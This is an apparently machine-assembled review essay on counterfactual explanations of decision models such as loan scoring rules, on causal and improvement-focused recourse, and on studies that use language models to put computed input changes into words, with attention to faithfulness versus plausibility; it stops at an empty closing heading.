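# Natural-language explanations of counterfactual changes in model-based decision support

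## Background: suggested input changes and the reasons given for them

A decision model is a classifier, rule system, optimiser, simulator or forecasting model whose output informs a decision. Banks use such models when deciding on loans, courts when setting bail, and hospitals when choosing treatments. People who receive an unfavourable decision usually want to know why it was made and what would have changed it. The second question is often easier for a computer to answer, because a program can try other inputs until the model's output changes, without anyone having to understand how the model works internally.

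A counterfactual change is a change to one or more of a model's inputs that would give a different output. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its usual form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wrote with European data protection law in mind, and hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

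They also acknowledged that these statements assert little. Someone may trust a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn. A different birthday would then end the trust, but that is a fact about the believer and implies nothing about star signs. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a model's output describes how the output depends on the inputs, and it requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the model.

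A suggested input change is hard to read as a bare list of values, so people now ask language models to describe it in sentences and explain why it would work. Sometimes they also ask the model to come up with the change. A language model's rationale is the written reasons it gives for a decision or a suggested change. The rationale can be false even when the change works, and readers can't easily tell when it is written fluently.

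### An invented loan rule

The following example is an invention, and no lender's formula stands behind it. A bank scores applicants by the rule

Score = income/10 − debt/5 + years in job/4

with money in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone at −2.5 or above. An applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 40 and 2 years in the job scores 4.5 − 8 + 0.5 = −3.0. The bank refuses. Raising the income to 50 brings the score to exactly −2.5, and so does cutting the debt to 37.5. Two more years in the job would do it too.

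Each of these changes is valid, meaning that it alters the decision model's output, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change to the same input would do so. Changing the income to 60 is valid but not minimal, and changing it to 49 is not valid because it leaves the score at −2.6.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two strengths of validity. A change is weakly valid if it flips the output when all other inputs stay the same, and strongly valid if the new values would give a different output whatever the other inputs were. The income of 50 is only weakly valid, because an applicant with that income and a debt of 45 scores −3.5. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an answer, use only new values and guarantee strong validity. For example, suppose a rule approves applicants who tick exactly one of two boxes, and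 an applicant has ticked neither. Ticking one box leads to approval only if the other stays empty, and ticking both leads to refusal, so no set of new values is strongly valid. "Validity" without qualification therefore has to mean weak validity.

### Searching for the closest change

The usual way of finding a counterfactual change is to treat it as a search. Write x for the actual input, h for the decision model and d for a measure of distance between inputs. The task is then to find the x′ that makes

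d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to h(x′) = the desired output.

Wachter and colleagues framed the search for an input change as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's score and y′ is the target. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the original input. They solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which gives the person several options.

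The suggested changes then depend mostly on how d measures distance. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes in each input. Unweighted, it treats one year in a job as equal to a thousand dollars, which is hard to justify. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median value in the data, so that changing an input that varies widely adds less to the total. Suppose these deviations, also invented, are 15 for income, 10 for debt and 3 for years in the job.

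| Change | New score | Unweighted distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 45 to 50 | −2.5 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Debt from 40 to 37.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Years in job from 2 to 4 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The unweighted measure selects waiting two more years, and the weighted measure selects reducing the debt. If incomes in the data were more spread out, with a deviation of 25, the raise would be the closest change, at a distance of 0.20. Euclidean (straight-line) distance favours small changes to every input, so it selects about $440 more income, $890 less debt and 1.1 more years in the job. All of these are correct solutions to the search problem, but they amount to very different advice.

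The same thing happens with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score and race. They then searched for inputs that would give an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, using unweighted Euclidean distance raised the grade average to 5.3, far outside the expected range, while barely changing the LSAT score. Using the weighted Manhattan distance raised the LSAT score to 33.5 and left the grade average unchanged. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

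That last requirement is valid but useless as advice. It could matter a great deal to someone contesting the decision, because it shows that the prediction depends on race. (A suggested change that leaves race alone does not show that race played no part.) Someone who wants a better result next time needs a change they can make, a property called actionability. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts inputs into those a person can act on, such as a bank balance; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those that cannot change, such as a birthplace. Recourse is a change that the affected person can make and that would reverse the decision.

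Even an actionable change may take one person far more effort than another. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) describes a bank that tells two applicants to earn $700 more a month, when one earns $8,000 and the other $1,200. An ordinary distance measure treats the two raises as equal. Measuring changes in population percentiles helps, but it still treats losing savings as being as hard as building them up. Beretta concludes that effort is partly subjective and that no fixed formula will capture it. This seems right, and it means that "the smallest change" in a letter to an applicant always depends on somebody's unstated choice of measure.

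A suggested change can also explain a result without telling the person what to do next. Beretta imagines a student who fails a test after getting five of ten multiple-choice questions right. The student would have passed by choosing answer A on question 3 and B on question 6. This is a good counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't help the student prepare for next week's exam, because it doesn't mention the topics to work on, derivatives and integrals.

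A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output, and SHAP values are a common kind. For the invented applicant, it might show that debt had the most influence, but not how far the debt would have to fall to change the output.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a language model writes to the applicant, "With an income of $50,000 you would be approved, because higher earners repay more reliably." This one sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

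The first half is a claim that the decision model would output yes for this input, and anyone who can run the model can check it. With the income set to 50 and the other inputs unchanged, the score is −2.5, so the claim is true.

The word "because" introduces a claim about why the decision model responds to the change as it does. Here the stated reason is poorly supported, since the rule has no term for repayment. The applicant is approved because each extra thousand dollars of income adds a tenth of a point and the application was half a point short. This rule is small enough to check by reading it. If a model is large or secret, an investigator has to vary the inputs, alone and together, and see whether the outputs change as the stated reason implies. A more charitable reading is that the bank gave income a positive weight after seeing that high earners repaid more often. That may be true,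 but it is a claim about how the bank built the rule, and only the bank's records could settle it.

A claim about the world says that making the change in reality would alter the real outcome. Most readers will take the sentence to imply that a raise would make this applicant a safer borrower. Loan records in which high earners default less often do not establish that, since reliable people may both earn more and repay more. Establishing it would require causal evidence, for instance from borrowers whose pay rose for reasons unrelated to their reliability. A real raise can also fail to bring the approval that the calculation predicts. If the applicant gets the raise by moving to a new employer, the years in the job drop to zero, the score returns to −3.0, and the bank refuses again.

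Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for language models that give accounts of human choices, separating predicting a choice, writing a believable reason for it, and explaining it. A system that predicts well and writes persuasive reasons will pass any test of the first two, whether or not those reasons have anything to do with why the person chose. With human choices, as with loan rules, the mistake is to treat evidence for an easier claim as evidence for a harder one.

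### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. Its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. (Writers on recourse also use "plausibility" to mean how realistic a suggested input is; a grade average of 5.3, for example, is not realistic.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider it dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge.

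Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation is good, the most obvious test of whether it matches the model. People who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Users doing better work with explanations is also weak evidence of a match. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model relied on.

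The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. One proxy especially relevant to suggested changes is counterfactual simulatability, or how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's output on changed inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The test compares observers' predictions with and without the explanation.

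Under the invented loan rule, a reader who believes that the bank approves higher earners because they repay will correctly predict approval at an income of 55. But that reader has no way of knowing that a debt of 45 would cancel the gain and bring the score back to −3.0. So a mistaken reason can lead to some correct predictions, and how many depends on which changed inputs the experimenter picks. Jacovi and Goldberg would probably not object to giving such a reason partial credit. They argue that an explanation simpler than the model must lose information somewhere, and that the useful question is how faithful it is, and for which inputs.

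### Three jobs for a language model

The most limited task for a language model is to word a change that another program has computed. Wachter and colleagues' program did this automatically without a language model, producing lines such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score (0)". A language model can make the result more readable and fit it to the reader's situation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, review a growing body of work that uses language models to explain other models in this general way. If the program that computed the change ran the decision model on the changed input, the claim about the output is sound before the language model words it. The language model can still misstate a number or add a reason that was never computed. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that even conventional explanations produced after training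 may not reflect how the model actually reached its output.

A more ambitious task is to suggest a change and also state its effect. The stated effect is a guess unless someone runs the decision model on the suggested input. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 66 studies of this kind of problem for text, in which a method edits a passage as little as possible so that a classifier gives it another label. Older methods often found the influential words first, sometimes with SHAP values, and then replaced them, so that "fantastic" in a happy sentence might become "terrible". Newer ones prompt a language model for the whole edit. Automation is attractive because one earlier project that paid people to edit the texts needed four to five minutes and about 80 cents for each one.

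The last job is for a language model to explain its own decision. The bank might replace its formula with a language model and ask for a verdict with reasons. It can still easily test a claim about the output by resubmitting the application with the higher income. A claim about the model is much harder to test, because there is no short rule to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sarkar, points out that a model generates such an explanation by the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process. Asking for reasons can even change the decision, so the bank may get an explanation of a different decision from the one it would have received without asking. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit these self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead treats them much like any other simplified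 description of a model, which is good to the extent that it helps people predict what the model will do.

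## Theory: what a change in a model's input shows about the world

A search for a counterfactual change finds a set of input values that the decision model would accept, but not how a person could reach them. Someone who needs an income of $50,000 has to ask for a raise, work more hours or change employer, and each of these can also change other inputs.

### Actions have side effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, treat an action as an intervention in a causal model. A causal model is a set of equations, one per input, that give each input's value in terms of other inputs and unmeasured background factors. Intervening on an input means setting its value directly and using the other equations to calculate the values that depend on it.

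In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 gets only to $200,000. The closest changes to a single input are a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The applicant's present figures give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Setting the salary to $85,000 then produces a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, where the ordinary search asked for $25,000.

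Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice growers who learn that a higher field would improve their yield. If every 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by about 1°C, moving uphill may leave the predicted yield unchanged. They prove that people who change only the listed inputs will, in general, reach the suggested values only if those inputs have no effect on any others. Otherwise, such people would have to keep the other inputs constant, which may be expensive or impossible.

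Karimi and colleagues propose causal recourse as an alternative, which searches for the action that takes the least effort and would lead to approval once all its effects are counted. In German credit data, the closest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer was being six years older. The causal search found that he could instead wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 such people, following the closest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice with one type of decision model, and 65% more with another. The researchers defined effort themselves and measured it within a causal model they had fitted, and nobody acted on the advice.

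In the invented loan example, the applicant's income rose to 50 with a new employer, but the loan was still refused because the years in the job fell to 0. Changing jobs caused both changes; the higher income didn't cause the shorter employment. Karimi and colleagues mention this kind of case but leave it to later work. A causal model that links only the bank's inputs to one another would miss it, so the causal model has to include actions as well.

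Once it does, "Earn 50" is the wrong advice whether the applicant changes jobs or stays another year. A new job would have to pay 55 to bring immediate approval. An applicant who stays would need only 47.5, because the extra year adds a quarter of a point.

### A better score without better prospects

A bank uses its score to predict repayment, but an action can raise the score without making repayment more likely. Suppose the applicant borrows 2.5 from a cousin to pay down debt that the bank can see. The recorded debt falls to 37.5 and the bank approves, although the applicant owes as much as before.

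König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a reversed decision "acceptance" and a real change in the predicted condition "improvement". They describe a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops but would be just as infectious. Causal recourse can also recommend the cough drops, because its only goal is to change the model's prediction. They therefore propose a third kind of search.

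| Method | Searches for | Condition in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The closest input | The model approves that input |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action | The model probably approves after the action and its side effects |
| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action | The applicant probably repays after the action and its side effects |

König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people. They had written the causal equations for the simulations, so they knew what each action would achieve. In the three of four simulations where some inputs were signs of the outcome rather than causes, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse produced improvement rates close to zero. One simulation predicted programming skill from inputs such as a university degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both older methods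 recommended only polishing the GitHub profile. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort. It also relied on correct causal equations, which a real employer or bank rarely has.

Even an applicant who only wants the loan has a reason to care about improvement, because lenders refit their models. When König and colleagues fitted other models of similar accuracy to the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice. They accepted people who had followed the improvement-focused advice at nearly the same rate as the original model did.

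A legal guarantee could protect the applicant instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has since changed. König and colleagues object that a lender that promises approval for a change that doesn't improve the applicant's chance of repaying has committed itself to misclassifying people. That is a real drawback, but it falls on the lender, which chose the advice, and it would give lenders a reason to recommend changes that do affect repayment.

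Advice can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) return to the GitHub case and suppose that many rejected applicants install tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, so the employer's refitted model ignores it and rejects the same applicants again. They find that this risk arises when advice tells people to change effects of the predicted outcome, or when the advice is itself based on those effects. They recommend advising people to act only on causes, such as by earning a degree. A degree teaches something, so future models will probably continue to reward it.

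Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, make the lender responsible for designing the scoring rule and the advice together. The lender deploys a rule, works out how applicants would respond to the advice, refits the rule to the changed population, and repeats. The researchers prove that, if scores are weighted sums of the inputs and applicants do not respond too strongly, this process settles on a rule that refitting no longer changes. To carry it out, the lender must know how each action affects both the inputs and actual repayment, and again, lenders tend to lack this knowledge.

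### What a suggested change takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few inputs. One is that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action in the world. The loan applicant's new job is a case where this assumption fails. They illustrate the failure with the same two routes, taking a better-paid job elsewhere and waiting for a raise.

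Another assumption is that the spread of values in the training data can put different inputs on a common scale. Two lenders with different data could give the same person different advice, and neither scale reflects how hard it would be for that person to wait a year or get a raise.

Explanations also tend to ignore how the facts behind a decision affect the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay because a lender values long employment. A higher income brings benefits well beyond the loan, so it may be the better goal even when another change would be smaller.

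The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, gives a yes or a no, and is monotonic, meaning that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job and marks down those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would lose the benefit of waiting. Lenders also set interest rates, as well as approving or refusing loans. A borrower who learns how to qualify may not realise that the advice leads only to an expensive loan, and that a cheaper one would have required different changes.

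An explanation's omissions can matter as much as its recommendations. An applicant told to "raise your income and reduce your debt" has no reason to think that length of employment counts, and may change jobs to follow the advice. A warning about what has to stay the same would often be more useful than a more precise income figure.

### Who chooses among the valid changes

The invented loan rule allows three minimal changes that each alter one input, and any number that alter several at once. For example, an income of 47.5 with a debt of 38.75 also scores exactly −2.5. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) accepts that the number of counterfactual explanations may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but argues that this need not be a problem because a program can quickly find short explanations and sort them by relevance. That addresses the computing problem,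 but somebody still has to decide what counts as relevant.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that methods define a minimal change differently and so return different valid explanations for the same person. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation. Some identify the present facts that would have to change, and others identify new values that would be enough to change the model's output. They find that nearly all existing programs produce the same type.

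*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports research in which most developers chose the final explanation by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. This does little harm when a company's own data scientists are looking for faults in a model. But when the provider's and recipient's interests conflict, the provider has an incentive to choose the explanation that suits it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that explains how to reach the interest rate most profitable to the lender. Every such explanation could be true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal how the provider chose them.

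The choice matters even more to someone who wants to challenge a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the inputs a lender should not use, such as race or gender, tend to be ones that people cannot easily change, whereas recourse requires inputs they can change. One explanation therefore cannot be expected to support both a challenge and recourse. The number of explanations needed to support a challenge also grows exponentially with the number of suspect inputs, and ten such inputs can combine in 1,023 ways.

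### Three replies and what they cost

Causal models address the problem of side effects most directly. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known, but add that anyone who takes advice directly from a counterfactual explanation also makes a causal assumption, either that the inputs do not affect one another or that people can keep the other inputs fixed without effort. This is a good answer to those who prefer the simpler method because it seems to assume less. But the argument does not supply the missing causal model, and a wrong model could produce bad advice that is stated confidently.

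A lender can instead offer several changes and let the applicant choose, so it doesn't have to guess which one the applicant would find easiest. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a diverse set will often be more informative than the single closest change. They also suggested calculating the effect of a higher income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

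Applicants can also set constraints themselves, by ruling out some changes or by trying changes in an interactive tool. This uses knowledge that only they have, although Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can always articulate everything that limits them. A lender could try to fill the gaps by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues regard that as a serious invasion of privacy in the name of applicants' autonomy.

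Diverse sets and interactive tools also reveal information about the model. With the invented rule, anyone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can use the three single-input changes alone to work out the relative weights of income, debt and years in the job, and where the cut-off lies. Firms that worry about trade secrets or gaming will resist disclosing that much. Barocas and colleagues would at a minimum require decision makers to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

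### When a written reason counts as an explanation

Wang, writing about human choices such as those between gambles, argues that current evidence shows that language models can generate reasons, but not that they can explain decisions. Wang assumes that an explanation must track whatever produced or shaped the choice, and that a result does not establish a stronger claim if a weaker system could also achieve it. The evidence that researchers usually offer does not meet these standards. Accurate prediction is not enough, because loss aversion, selective attention, rules of thumb and noise can all fit the same choices. Convincing reasons are also insufficient, since people give them even for choices that experimenters have secretly altered.

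Wang takes more seriously the reasoning that a model writes while predicting a person's choice, particularly when researchers have trained the model on whether its predictions come true. This reasoning may help the model predict the choice and still misdescribe how the person made it.

To earn more credit, researchers would first have to specify what their explanation is about. For gambles, this might be loss sensitivity, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They would then need a test that a system should fail if it only predicts choices and writes believable reasons. They could change the reference point for gains and losses, or use pairs of gambles for which loss sensitivity and general risk aversion predict different choices. They could also withhold or swap the outcome before asking for the reason. A success would support a claim only about the task and population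 tested. Wang sets no numerical pass mark, arguing that different kinds of explanation need different measurements.

Tests of this kind are much easier to run on a decision model, because an investigator can rerun it with any input. Suppose an investigator tells a language model that the loan applicant was approved at an income of 49, when the true score at that income is −2.6 and the bank would refuse. If the language model explains this false result as persuasively as the true result at 50, the persuasiveness of its explanations is not evidence that it has identified the rule.

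The best objection is that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible reason already counts as an explanation. People's own accounts of their choices are selective and often composed afterwards, so it may seem unfair to hold language models to a higher standard. Wang replies that cognitive scientists also treat people's accounts as data that need checking. This answers the charge of unfairness, but it is less clear how many rival explanations a study must exclude. Wang asks a study to exclude only those that its own design makes plausible, and researchers will disagree about which ones qualify.

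## Systems that put computed changes into words

When another program has computed a change and confirmed that it works, a language model only has to describe it, but it can still misreport the result. If the search finds that the invented loan applicant needs an income of 50 and a second change, the letter might give the income as 55 or leave out the second change. A program can catch either error by comparing the letter with the computed values.

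The letter might also add an unsupported reason, such as the earlier claim that higher earners repay more reliably. Comparing the letter with the search result cannot show whether the reason is true, because the search produces no reasons. Researchers who build these systems have mostly measured misreporting or asked readers what they think of the text.

### Filling in templates

The simplest way to protect against misreporting is to have a program, rather than a language model, copy the computed values into prepared sentences. Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues chose this method in *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) because language models of the time, such as GPT-3, still got numbers wrong.

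The researchers first studied how people word such advice. They gave 33 undergraduates computed changes for rejected loan applications and asked them to write guidance for the applicants. Of the 108 answers analysed, 23 were vague about how large a change had to be, and 20 left out some of the changes. The students had no training in the field, but their answers show that people misreport computed changes too.

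Salimi and colleagues then sorted inputs into four kinds and wrote different sentences for each. In simplified form:

| Kind of input | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The person can change it directly | Reduce [input] from [old value] to [new value] |
| The person can change it only by acting on something else | Take steps to increase [input] to [new value] |
| Fixed, not sensitive | A value of [new value] for [input] would give a better chance of approval |
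| Fixed and sensitive, such as race | Your [input] has contributed to the rejection |

Of 131 inputs in six datasets from health, education and finance, only nine were judged to be directly changeable by people, while 72 were judged indirectly changeable and 50 fixed. A program that words every change as an instruction will therefore often tell people to do something impossible.

However, rewording changes to fixed inputs can make the advice wrong. Suppose the search changed both an applicant's income and their sex. The text would tell the applicant to raise their income and mention that their sex contributed to the rejection. But the search tested the two changes together, so the higher income might not be enough by itself. It is safer to stop the search from changing fixed inputs. The claim that the applicant's sex contributed could also be false if the search changed more inputs than it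 needed to.

To test the templates, Salimi and colleagues recruited 60 people and kept the 54 who passed an attention check. One group read the new sentences, and the other read a basic version that treated every input as changeable and gave advice such as changing a parent's level of education to a bachelor's degree. Readers of the new version rated it significantly higher for feasibility in all three subject areas, and for acceptability in health and education. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on how well expressed or how sensitive the text seemed. With about nine readers per group in each area, the evidence is weak. The researchers also report using a test designed for paired ratings, although different people rated the two versions.

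Readers of the new version wanted more detail on how to make the changes. One pointed out that a homeowner advised to rent would have to sell the house first. A template can include such practical detail only if someone has written it in advance, which is one reason to try a language model.

### From several changes to one piece of advice

A single computed change shows one way to get a different result, but most people find a long list of changes hard to interpret. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes and Vitrià (2024) used GPT-4o to turn such a list into advice. They divided the task into small steps because language models at the time were unreliable at long chains of reasoning.

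Their worked example is a married 41-year-old man with a school education who works 30 hours a week in a blue-collar job. A classifier predicts that he earns less than $50,000 a year.

1. A program called DiCE computes five profiles that are similar to his but that the classifier puts in the higher income group. It looks for variety, so that the man does not see only one route.
2. GPT-4o compares the profiles with the original and lists the main reasons for the different result, so that the reader doesn't have to compare rows of data.
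3. GPT-4o writes a short program that counts how many of the profiles contain each change. The researchers run it outside the language model. This should expose reasons with no support in the profiles, and it ranks the others.
4. GPT-4o writes the advice, giving more weight to changes with higher counts.

In the example, three of the five profiles had more education, so GPT-4o put education first. It also wrongly listed being divorced as a reason for higher income "even with the same education and occupation". The only divorced man among the five had also moved from blue-collar to professional work. The counting program searched for the word "Divorced", found it once, and accepted the reason. GPT-4o repeated the mistake in the final advice, adding that changing one's marital status was not a practical recommendation.

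GPT-4o's list of reasons and the count also omitted one profile's change of the man's sex to female. GPT-4o advised that working more hours could help, although none of the profiles had longer hours and two had shorter ones. Counting how often a change appears cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the same profile. A stronger third step would have rerun the classifier with only the marital status changed, and then with only the occupation changed.

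Fredes and Vitrià evaluated the finished advice by giving it back to GPT-4o with the person's original data and a description of the dataset, but without the computed profiles. They asked GPT-4o to write a new profile that would receive the higher prediction, then ran the classifier on it. Across 100 cases, between 72% and 93% of these profiles received the higher prediction, depending on the set-up. The rate was highest with five computed profiles and a prompt without a worked example, and lowest when three separately written explanations were merged.

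These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. GPT-4o had probably already learned that graduates in professional jobs tend to earn more, so it might have written successful profiles without any advice. Between 10% and 27% of its profiles already existed in the dataset, and Fredes and Vitrià could not rule out that it had memorised some of them. In the worked example, it gave the man a degree, a professional job and self-employment, which is well beyond a minimal change. Repeating the test with no advice, or with advice written for somebody else, would show how much the advice contributed. The researchers did not test the advice on human readers, which they acknowledge is needed.

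### Checking a form instead of the text

Describing a change is harder when the input is a network. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024) worked with classifiers that assign scientific papers to topics using each paper's words and citation links. They used existing programs to compute changes that would move a paper to a different topic, by either deleting citation links or changing the paper's words. They then prompted open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, in five sizes, to explain the changes.

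Each language model also had to fill in a structured form with the paper's identity, its new topic, and its words and linked papers before and after the change. A program compared the form with the data and accepted only exact matches. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, got nothing right. The largest, with 14 billion, identified the right paper in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. For the paper as it stood after the change, it listed all the linked papers correctly in only 50% to 76% of cases, and all the words in 35% to 58%.

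People then rated the largest model's explanations on one of the two datasets. Explanations of changed words averaged between 3.6 and 4.4 out of 5 on five questions about clarity and ease of understanding, while explanations of deleted links averaged about 3. The researchers showed raters only explanations with at least five of the six form entries correct, so a typical explanation would probably have scored lower.

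In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) tried to get good explanations from models small enough to run cheaply. One small model writes three drafts about the same computed change, and a second compares them, resolves their contradictions and writes a final version. Both learn by distillation, which means they are trained to imitate the output of a larger model, in this case a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

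The researchers used the income data from Fredes and Vitrià's work and a dataset of Titanic passengers, with a small decision tree as the decision model for each. Their strictest measure was the share of forms that listed every changed input with its correct old and new values.

| System | Income data | Titanic data |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| Trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, alone | 48.5% | 74.0% |
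| Trained model with 3 billion parameters, alone | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Drafts from the 0.5-billion model, final version from the 3-billion model | 98.0% | 78.0% |

Giorgi and colleagues emphasise how much the second model improves on the first. On the income data, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well without drafts, so most of the gain seems to come from using a larger trained model. The drafts helped more on the Titanic data. The two-model system took 12.3 seconds per explanation, compared with 20.5 for the large model, and used 62% less energy.

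A model could list every value in the form correctly and still write a false explanation beneath it, although the researchers assume that a model that fills in the form accurately has understood the change. In their own example, the computed change gave a divorced white man in blue-collar work a wife, a white-collar job and a different race. One draft attributed the new result partly to his being older. The second model detected that his age had not changed, but its working notes offered only a guess about race, that the change "might have a slight positive effect".

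The decision tree had at most four levels, so rerunning it with the race set back to white would easily have shown whether the change of race was necessary.

Fifteen people also rated the explanations for language, clarity and coherence. The two-model system averaged between 4.0 and 4.6 out of 5 on the five questions, about the same as the large model, while the smallest model alone averaged around 3. The questions did not cover whether the reasons were true. Giorgi and colleagues warn that persuasive but subtly inaccurate explanations could hide faults in a decision model.

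### Stories that readers find convincing

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write stories about why a model had made its prediction. "CFstories" explain counterfactual changes to images, and "SHAPstories" explain SHAP values for tabular data.

For a CFstory, a program divides a misclassified image into labelled parts, such as "person" or "cloud". It blurs each part in turn and runs the image classifier again. If blurring a part changes the classification, that blurring is the counterfactual change. GPT-4 receives the part's label, the two classifications and a written description of the image.

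One photograph showed a lighthouse that the classifier had labelled a missile. Blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 explained that the cloud's shape and position might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The computed result supports the claim that the cloud mattered, but not that its resemblance to a trail was the reason. The classifier might have responded to the contrast between the cloud and the tower, or to something else that blurring removed. Replacing the cloud with one of a different shape would be a first step in testing these explanations.

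Martens and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 82 respondents. Each respondent wrote an explanation for a misclassified image, then compared it with GPT-4's explanation, called a CFstory. Respondents found the CFstory at least as convincing as their own explanation in 75.4% of the comparisons. The researchers also report a tenfold gain in speed, but this compares the 68 seconds people took to write a story with the 5 seconds they took to read and judge one.

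For the same survey, the researchers had GPT-4 write a second set of stories without telling it which part of the image had changed the classification. Respondents still found 66.8% of these at least as convincing as their own. GPT-4 had no evidence about what the classifier relied on, so a story evidently doesn't need such evidence to be convincing. The ratings measure plausibility, because readers can judge whether a story fits the picture and their general knowledge but cannot see what the classifier did.

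For a SHAPstory, GPT-4 receives a description of the dataset, the prediction, whether the prediction was correct, and each input's value and SHAP value. The researchers prompt the model to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important inputs. They used data on football matches, school performance and German loan applications.

A sample of 66 people from the general public found the SHAPstories convincing in 93.2% of cases. A group of 36 data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values and could compare the stories against them, found them convincing in 77.8% of cases. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". A further survey found that stories helped people answer some questions about the model.

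The researchers did check for one kind of misreporting in the CFstories. Every story mentioned the part of the image that had changed the classification, compared with 79.7% of the explanations that respondents wrote. They report no such check for the SHAPstories, but one was needed, because in their published example GPT-4 wrote that a loan applicant who rents his home lived in his own house. People could easily find that story convincing without noticing the mistake.

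### Automatic checks with newer models

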